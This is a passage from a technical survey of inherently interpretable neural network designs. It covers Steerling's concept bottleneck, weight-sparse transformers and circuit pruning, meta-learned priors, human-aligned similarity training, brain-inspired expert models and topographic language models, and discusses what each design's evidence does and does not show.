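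They do not count the faster improvement as a benefit of the module. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which probably made them perform unusually poorly, so the later gains looked larger. In Steerling, it makes up only about 4%. The module's share falls as models grow because the list of concepts stays the same length. The share would fall more slowly if larger models needed longer lists, and Madsen and colleagues hope eventually to use millions of concepts.

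The evidence also covers a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude they describe. The budgets they list for the curves span a factor of about 17 without the module and 31 with it. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these. A more flexible curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual loss of 2.72. But there is no matching model without the module, so the size of the penalty at that scale is unknown.

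Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. Steerling's average is about 11% lower in relative terms, which is consistent with its developers' statement that it comes within roughly 10% of its peers. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but was well behind OLMo 2 7B, which scored 67.3%.

This comparison cannot show how much the concepts themselves lower Steerling's scores. Steerling's training data contained little mathematics and code, and its training schedule hid too many words at once for a long period, so some of the gap probably has other causes. The version people would talk to, which was also trained to follow instructions, is considerably further behind. It averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, about a quarter below the 45.4% average for five peers.

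### What the interpretability scores measure

Madsen and colleagues tracked four scores as the models grew. All four tended to improve with more computation, for both next-token and diffusion models. Larger models mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while more training data mainly improved the match between concepts and words. For Steerling itself, the scores were as follows:

| Score | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
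|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (out of 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (out of 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the module detects the right concepts, because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, as the labelling model's results on new text suggest, a module that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

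Concept contribution measures how much of a word's score comes from the module and not from the remainder:

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

In the example with "bat", the named concepts add 2.7, the unnamed ones 0.8 and the remainder 0.5, so the result is (2.7 + 0.8)/4, or 0.875. Swapping the named and unnamed contributions would give the same result. Steerling's 0.876 therefore covers named and unnamed concepts together. The share of its predictions carried by named concepts alone could be large or small, and that share matters most to someone who wants to read an explanation.

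Known concept alignment tests the names more directly. A language model reads the words that a concept's vector promotes most strongly and scores how well they fit the concept's name. A score of 3 means that some words fit and many do not, and 4 means that most fit. Steerling's average of about 3.8 is good evidence that most of the vectors are at least related to their names.

A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions. Editing the concepts does change Steerling's output, which counts against the objection. The objection is stronger against the scores, because training directly lowered the concept and independence losses and indirectly raised concept contribution. Pretraining put no such pressure on alignment. Later steering training did encourage concepts to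 promote their typical words, but alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77, so it does not account for the result.

### When "sports" also means gender

Leakage occurs when a concept variable contains information that its human label does not mention. It can happen even when the concept's main words fit the label. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable called "sports" also contains information about gender.

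In Steerling this could happen in two ways. The strength of "sports" might usually be 0.9 in passages about men's teams and 0.6 in passages about women's teams, so that gender could be inferred from the number. Or the concept's vector might promote "he" as well as "coach" and "goal". In both cases, the equation would correctly predict the effect of turning "sports" down, but the label would be wrong. Someone who read that "sports" had made the model write "he" would not learn that the variable was partly about gender.

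Training can reward a model for storing extra information in a concept's variable. If a little information about gender in the "sports" variable helps the model guess the next word, adding it lowers the language-modelling loss. Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the second part of the network on the true concept labels, so that it never learned to use anything extra in the predicted scores.

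Steerling's training at first always replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, then reduced this to half the time. When Madsen and colleagues phased out the replacement completely in a smaller model, alignment stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when they kept it at half. Accuracy hardly changed, so benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the lower alignment.

True labels are not available when a model is in use, so Steerling had to learn to work without them. Mid-training phased out the replacement, and the later training on instructions never used it. The language-modelling loss could then push extra information into the named concepts, and mainly the concept loss limited this. Average alignment did not fall, which is encouraging, but the score would not detect whether a concept's strength varied with gender.

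The independence loss does not resolve this question either, because it measures only linear overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, and the gender information in this example is inside a named one. The loss also rose from 1.546 to 2.863 when the model learned to follow instructions, so the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more in the version intended for users.

A direct test would be to change only the gender of the players in passages about sport and check whether the strength of "sports" changed. Researchers could repeat this for other pairs of concepts, but with more than 33,000 concepts they could check only a small fraction of the pairs. None of the four scores is based on such a comparison.

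A fixed concept library helps with one problem of post-hoc explanation, which is that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can find different features. Two copies of Steerling trained from different seeds would use the same list of concept names, but they could still give those concepts different contributions to the same answer, or encode different information under the same names.

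### Other ways to build a bottleneck

CB-LLM, a 2025 design for language models, also combines named concepts with a side channel. It uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel, which should force the model to get that information from the named part. Steerling's independence loss serves a similar purpose but penalises only linear overlap. CB-LLM's concept lists are much narrower than Steerling's. Its concepts for a collection of news articles include world, sport, business and technology news, which suit a classifier but could not describe most of what a general model writes.

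Backpack models use a weighted sum of word-sense vectors instead of concepts, with several fixed vectors $v_i$ for each word in the vocabulary:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are never negative and depend on the context $x$. In a sentence about mortgages, for example, a sense of "bank" that promotes "loan" and "deposit" could get a high weight, and a sense that promotes "river" a low weight. An editor can change a sense vector and know that its meaning does not shift with the context. Nobody has to label concepts before training, but people have to work out afterwards what each sense means. They also can't tell from the sum how the network computes the weights.

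Codebook features need no labels either. The network has to approximate its hidden state with a few vectors from a learned codebook, and the rest of the computation uses the approximation. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the codebook takes part in producing the output. People can often interpret the resulting features, but according to Gao and colleagues, researchers have tested the method only on relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks.

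Steerling's main advantage over these designs is its scale. Madsen and colleagues say earlier concept bottlenecks and Backpack models were substantially smaller and used far fewer concepts. Steerling's main weakness compared with a strict bottleneck is that every prediction can also draw on unnamed concepts and a remainder.

### What happens before the concepts

Steerling's module comes after 32 layers of ordinary computation, so it shows which concepts reach the output layer but not how the earlier layers computed them. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They say that inherent interpretability covers particular questions about an output and does not make every neuron or attention head understandable.

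The limit matters most when an answer takes several steps. Suppose such a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The module might show that "Texas" contributed strongly to the answer "Austin", which would be useful, but it would not show how the network got from Dallas to Texas. If the library had only a broader concept, such as "state capitals", that concept could support "Austin" and "Sacramento" equally, and the choice between them would have to depend on unnamed concepts.

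Arithmetic is harder still for this approach. A concept called "addition" might explain why the model wrote a number after "36 + 59 =", but not why it wrote 95. Explaining the 95 would require variables for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Atlas finds its concepts by identifying what a few sentences of text are about, so it is much more likely to find topics than the temporary results of a calculation. Madsen and colleagues describe the library as mostly topics.

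Designers could add more bottlenecks to the earlier layers, but they would need names for the steps that happen there and labels showing when each step occurs. People can label a passage "baseball" by reading it, but text rarely contains labels for the intermediate steps a network uses to predict the next word.

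## Training networks with few connections

Designers can limit a network's connections to make its intermediate steps easier to trace, without naming any of those steps. A neuron in an ordinary network may take input from thousands of others, so tracing an answer backwards soon involves almost the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with most weights set to exactly zero. A weight of zero is a missing connection, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs.

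### Keeping only the largest weights

The models have much the same design as GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. In each training step, an ordinary update $\Delta W$ changes every weight in a matrix $W$ slightly, including those that are currently zero. The procedure then keeps the $k$ largest weights, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{TopK}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

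A missing connection can therefore return if an update makes it large enough. Training begins with all the weights and lowers $k$ gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. At most points in the computation, the models also keep only about a quarter of the activations.

Suppose a network has to store the fact that the current token is inside a string. A later neuron needs 50 connections to read this fact if it is spread over 50 channels (single numbers) of the residual stream, but only one if it is stored in a single channel. A tight limit on connections therefore favours storing each fact in one channel.

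### Finding the smallest circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the model has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because adding to a set takes different code from adding to a string.

For each task, they pruned the model to find a small circuit that could still do it. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning method gives each node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

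$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes left on}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method prefers small circuits. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

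At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, which has no limit on connections. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it. The researchers then worked out by hand how three circuits operated, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these examples do not show how readable a typical circuit is.

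### How the model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a single quote must end with one, and the same goes for double quotes. In this task the string follows a parenthesis, and the model reads the parenthesis and quote together as one token. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in four steps:

1. The opening token writes values to the residual stream that depend on the type of quote.
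2. Two neurons in the first layer read these values. One is positive for either type of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
4. A positive signal makes the model close with a double quote, and a negative one with a single quote.

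The third step uses three numbers. The last token supplies a query $q$, and each earlier token $t$ supplies a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The head computes

$$\sum_t a_t v_t \qquad \text{where} \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose $q$ is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The quote then gets about 94% of the attention. If its value is −1, which represents a single quote, and the other values are 0, the head outputs about −0.94 and the model closes the string with a single quote. This is how the circuit ignores the words inside the string.

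The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses only nine. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data. The circuit therefore explains how the model closes strings in this task, but it doesn't fully explain what the circuit's parts do elsewhere.

### A circuit that predicted a mistake

Another task was to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The model first marks each opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

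Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. With $m$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the average is $m/n$. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05 and the list is misclassified as flat.

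Given this circuit, the model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model did make this mistake, and that its errors tracked the size of the averaged signal. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model made the opposite mistake and closed the list with two brackets.

This is better evidence than reproducing the model's usual answers, because the researchers predicted the mistake from the circuit and then observed it on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same kind of average, but the researchers did not trace their circuits, and a small model could lose track of a long list for other reasons.

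The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its simplest diagram, which has seven nodes and four edges. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out 59 other units with another 1,217 connections. They removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

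### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Pruning can also produce a circuit that works differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks.

Drori then used the pruning method to search for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts with other uses.

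In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The correct pronoun depends on the first name. If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori pruned one model 100 times on such sentences, with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits left out the rule that the model was using, so they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model still gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81% on average.

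Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning method rather than in sparse training. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test in which unused nodes take values from other inputs. The prediction about long lists is less vulnerable to this criticism because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the complete model.

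### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits are only useful for the tasks researchers have thought to test. If individual connections had clear roles, people could read a network without choosing a task first. This would help even if the neurons of ordinary networks are already readable, as Cammarata argues. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large weights can connect readable parts that never interact on real text, so these weights suggest a relationship that the model does not use.

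In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights in four small models. They set a weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

To score a rule $f$, they compared the model's normal loss $L_0$, its loss $L_\varnothing$ without the weight, and its loss $L_f$ with the weight restored only where the rule applies:

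$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only at numbers lowers the loss to 2.001. The rule "numbers" then recovers 90% of the effect. The opposite rule, which restores the weight everywhere except at numbers, should recover very little. A rule passed only if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to at most half of the text.

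| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model, same architecture | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity raised their strictest score from 1.5% to 9.6%. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports a higher range of 17–35% for sparse models, which matches the results on one new sample. The July paper's abstract gives 12–31%, which matches none of the columns.

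Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, though some may have had roles the rules could not express. The rules tested nearby words and could not easily describe meaning or anything spread over a long passage. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

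Even with a successful rule, we know only when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivial to interpret, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true, but knowing which connections are absent does not explain the ones that remain.

### What sparsity costs

With the model's total size fixed, removing more weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because there were more possible connections to choose from. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

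Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. This is a much larger increase than Guide Labs reported for its concept modules. One reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the general-purpose units that suit scattered weights. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

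Gao and colleagues think better methods could make sparse models more efficient, but that they are unlikely ever to match dense ones. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, and to learn from them which patterns to look for in stronger dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

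### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. The OpenAI researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them at matching points. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

Training rewards accurate translation and also tests whether the two models can take over from each other. For example, the dense model runs as far as point $i$, the encoder $f_i$ translates its activations $h_i$, and the remaining sparse layers $S_i$ finish the prediction. The loss

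$$\mathrm{KL}\left(y,\; S_i(f_i(h_i))\right)$$

measures how far the result is from the dense model's own prediction $y$. A similar loss covers switches from the sparse model to the dense one.

The researchers tested bridges on two tasks, using models with four layers. In the first, they found the sparse model's channel for quote type, changed it from double to single, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they edited a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's answer moved in the right direction, but less strongly.

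A bridge can therefore transfer a useful edit from one model to the other. Both tests changed one channel at a time, so they are weak evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit. The sparse model is also a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, and it could reach the same answers differently.

### Making existing models sparser

Later projects have mostly tried to avoid training a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

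$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a small path that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way. After some further training, the resulting model had a loss of 3.44 and had used about 21 million tokens. They also trained a weight-sparse version of GPT-2 Small from scratch, which reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. Both models had about 27 million nonzero weights.

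On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, so pruning had not found parts the model needed. But that model had lost only about 68% of its weights and had no limit on its activations, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's much sparser models. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

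Researchers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many tokens attend to each other. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trains existing models to use as few attention links as possible while keeping the loss below a set limit. OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, kept only 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. This is the best evidence so far that some kind of sparsity can work in a larger general model. The method makes the routes between tokens easier to follow, but it leaves the neurons as densely connected as before.

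*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains an existing model to concentrate one behaviour in a smaller circuit, so that researchers can test every combination of the circuit's parts. This circuit describes the retrained model, but the original may have worked differently.

### Few connections and human concepts

Limiting connections biases a network towards simplicity, measured by the number of weights. This can make the network's computation easier to write as a causal model, because each part depends directly on only a few others. But it does not specify which causes or concepts the network should use, and the computation can still be a poor account of the subject.

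The bracket circuit's algorithm is easy to explain, but it is neither the correct rule nor the one a person would use. The depth of a list increases by one at each opening bracket and decreases by one at each closing bracket, so a person who kept count would be right for a list of any length. The network instead took an average, which needs few connections and works for short lists.

Bernhard Schölkopf helped formulate the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis and also worked on the sparse attention study, which describes sparsity as a structural prior. But the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is about causal rules in the world, and a network with few connections may not have learned those rules, since a shortcut that works on the training data may need even fewer connections.

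A small circuit can also use features that people have no name for. A detector for the V shape shared by cats and cars could need very few connections, as could a detector for a pattern much harder to describe. Some features in OpenAI's sparse models carry information in their strength as well as in whether they are active. When the researchers restricted each node to two values, models with fewer nonzero weights generally lost more performance than others of the same total size. Removing weights made the circuits smaller but could also make each node harder to describe.

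## Giving models human-like inductive biases

A network that learned more like people do might arrive at familiar concepts without anyone labeling them. Researchers use "human-like" in at least three senses. A network may have the same expectations as a person before it sees any data, and so draw the same conclusions from a few examples. It may represent two things as similar when people judge them similar. Or it may divide work among its parts as the brain does. A network could be human-like in only one of these senses. For example, it might group animals as people do but need millions of pictures to learn how.

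Lake and colleagues argued for human-like learning mainly because it should make machines more capable. Most later experiments have measured how well networks generalise or how closely they match human data, rather than how easily people can explain the networks.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Someone who sees the strings AB, ABAB and ABABAB will probably guess that the rule is "repeat AB". An ordinary neural network usually needs many more examples. A Bayesian learner can manage with few because it starts with a prior, which gives each possible rule a probability before any data arrive, and the prior can favour simple rules. But searching through the possible rules takes far too long for anything as complicated as English. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a neural network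 the prior without the search:

1. They wrote a Bayesian model that builds formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule) out of basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one. Languages that need few operations are more probable.
2. They sampled a language from this model and drew some training strings and test strings from it.
3. They copied the network, trained the copy briefly on the training strings, and measured its errors on the test strings.
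4. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn the language better, then repeated the process with other languages.

This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. If $\theta$ stands for the starting weights and $U_L(\theta)$ for the weights after brief training on language $L$, the procedure looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{L}\left[\text{Loss}_{\text{test}(L)}\left(U_L(\theta)\right)\right]$$

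McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network, an LSTM, on 56 formal languages it had not encountered before. It needed about as few examples as a leading Bayesian model, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. It also took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian model.

McCoy and Griffiths also trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. Its perplexity was 19.67, barely better than the 19.75 of a network without meta-learning. The benefit was sometimes larger with less text. When they trained a small network on one thirty-second of the words, meta-learning lowered its perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. Meta-learning also helped with repeated phrases, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which makes sense because repetition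 was one of the basic operations. On one set of grammar tests, the advantage disappeared when they left out such sentences. The method worked less well on transformers, which is a serious limitation because nearly all domain-general language models are transformers.

If the network acquired the chosen prior, anyone who knew the prior could predict which rule the network would infer from a few strings. This would be a useful but partial explanation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation and the algorithm that carries it out. A prior is part of the description of the goal, so two networks could favour the same simple rules but apply them through quite different steps.

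### What the network acquired instead

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubted that the network had acquired a preference for simplicity. They generated 5,000 formal languages of varying complexity and meta-trained some networks mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. If meta-learning passes on the prior behind the training languages, the networks trained mostly on complex languages should have done worse afterwards, but there was no real difference between the two groups.

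Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on a single language. Some did as well as networks meta-trained on 5,000, provided the language required a useful skill. Strings in one such language consist of some number of As, the same number of Bs and the same number of Cs, so a network has to count to learn it. Networks meta-trained on languages that need no counting or similar memory gained little. Meta-learning did not help at all with GRUs, a related kind of network that earlier work had found unable to count in this way.

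They conclude that meta-learning gives a network mechanisms, such as counters, that it can reuse on later tasks. This would help interpretability more than a preference for simplicity would, because a counter is a variable that a person can follow. But they inferred the counters from performance and did not look for them inside the networks. An interchange intervention could test this directly by replacing the supposed count on one string with the count from another and checking whether the network ends the string where the new count implies it should.

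*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the meta-trained network has no prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing each hypothesis's fit to the data against its prior probability. The network starts from better weights, but further training only fits it to the data. In the original study, training on each language stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data when there were 10 or 100 strings. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, errors on new strings grew, most clearly for languages with many possible strings. Stopping early could act as a kind of prior, since it keeps the network close to its starting weights. Well and colleagues reply that the theory behind this idea covers only a much simpler case, and that the method does not determine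 when to stop.

They also criticise the original score, which considers only the 25 most common strings in each language. For the language made of $n$ As followed by $n$ Bs, a network trained on 1,000 strings, the longest with an $n$ of 16, got a perfect score. Well and colleagues tested it with $n$ up to 1,000 and found that it never ended a string in the right place when $n$ was above 38. Training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45, whereas the Bayesian model had learned the exact rule.

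A limit of 38 is well beyond the training data, so the network had learned more than a list of strings. But it would be wrong to say that it checks whether the numbers match in long strings, just as it would be wrong to say that OpenAI's sparse model counts the open brackets. We cannot assume that a network uses a human rule just because we designed its training to favour that rule.

### Agreeing with people about what is similar

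People shown a lizard, a frog and a fern will probably pick the fern as the odd one out. A vision model may instead group the lizard with the fern because both pictures are green and have similar textures. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that such models captured similarities between closely related things fairly well but often missed broader ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals.

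Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used a small set to train a "teacher" model that could supply many more. They learned a linear transformation that made an existing vision model's representations match people's choices and uncertainty on pictures of 1,854 objects. They used this teacher to sort ordinary photographs into clusters, drew two photographs from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the teacher's similarity score for each pair. They then trained other vision models to reproduce these scores.

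For photographs $i$, $j$ and $k$ with representations $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$, the similarity of a pair is $S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the probability that $i$ and $j$ belong together is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the similarities are 2 for the lizard and frog, 1 for the lizard and fern, and 0 for the frog and fern, the model gives the lizard and frog a probability of about 67% of being the most similar pair, which makes the fern the most likely odd one out. Training reduces the gap between these probabilities and the teacher's, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights.

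To test the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new choices from 473 people. They counted a model as right if it agreed with the majority:

| What the three pictures show | Before (%) | After (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Things within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

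The ranges cover several vision models. A model can score above the human figure because individual people often disagree with the majority. The retrained models also tended to be uncertain about the choices that took people longest. Their accuracy usually improved on practical tasks too, such as recognising a category from a single example, where 32 of 40 comparisons showed a gain.

This is strong evidence that training can make a model's similarities more human. It is weaker evidence that people can read the model, because the loss depends only on similarities. If we rotate every representation by the same matrix $R$, then

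$$(Rx_i)\cdot(Rx_j) = x_i \cdot x_j$$

so all the similarities stay the same while the individual numbers become different mixtures. One version might have a neuron for "animal" and another might spread "animal" over hundreds of neurons, and the human judgements cannot tell them apart. The penalty on the weights keeps a model near its original arrangement, but nobody chose that arrangement to be readable. Researchers would still have to find out which directions mattered and how later layers used them.

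### Experts modelled on brain networks

Neuroscientists have found brain networks that respond mainly to language, to demanding problems, to other people's thoughts, or to memories and imagined events. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built language models with four corresponding experts, called language, logic, social and world. They started with an existing model of about one billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, one for each expert. At each layer, a router sends each token to one of the copies.

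The copies start out identical, so training has to make them specialise. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o assign each sentence to one of the four experts. They first trained each expert on its own sentences, then trained the router to choose among the experts, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples without expert labels. The experts largely kept their roles during this last and longest stage.

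The experts' roles affected the answers. Removing the logic expert substantially lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert usually reduced performance to chance on every test. However, removing the world expert hurt performance on some social problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried to identify the experts with the tests neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. This worked for the language and logic experts but not for the social one, perhaps because the social test had only ten pairs of examples.

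Specialisation did not reduce average performance. The version based on OLMo averaged 38.7% on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same data and 37.6% for one whose experts had received random sentences. The corresponding averages for Llama were 36.3%, 35.8% and 33.6%. The gains are small, and the ordinary Llama model did better on some individual tests. The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* adds models with three billion parameters and reports that the specialised Llama models behaved more like people in classic psychology experiments.

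The experts make the model more interpretable by design, but the explanation is very coarse. If the router sends "36 + 59" to the logic expert, we know which part of the model handled the sum, but not how it got 95. Each expert is a full copy of the original layers, so it is presumably as hard to interpret as they were.

Researchers disagree about whether similar specialists appear without this kind of training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they do. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) disabled experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts, following a plan fixed in advance. It concluded that most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test. Routing mathematics to certain experts is therefore weak evidence that only those experts can do mathematics.

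### Neighbouring units with similar jobs

In the brain, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. The order of neurons in an ordinary network layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. *Brain-like functional organization in Topographic Transformer models of language processing* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) describes the resulting space as disorganised and difficult to visualise and interpret, and gives this as a reason for adding a brain-like layout.

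Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, did this for a small language model by placing the 784 units of each layer output on a 28-by-28 grid. For each layer $k$, let $r_k$ list how strongly the activations of each pair of units are correlated, and let $d_k$ list how close together each pair is. The spatial loss is

$$\text{SL}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{corr}(r_k, d_k)\right)$$

which is 0 if closeness and correlation match perfectly and ½ if they are unrelated. Training adds this loss, with a weight of 2.5 per layer, to the usual loss for predicting the next word.

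The model was not trained on brain data, but it developed clusters of units that responded more to verbs or more to nouns, like those seen in brain scans. On a scale where 1 means perfect clustering, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model without the spatial loss and 0.96 for the brain data. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, the scores rose to 0.81 with the spatial loss and 0.60 without it. The clusters were much stronger for concrete words than for abstract ones, as in studies of people. Unlike the brain's language regions, the language units in both models did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words.

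The layout reduced performance only slightly. The model's loss on new text was 3.08 instead of 2.97, and the model scored five points lower on a grammar test but three points higher on a set of general language tasks. *TopoNets* reports a similar method for vision and language models that does not greatly reduce performance. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues combine vision, hearing and language in one model and aim to avoid the fragmented maps that come from arranging each layer separately.

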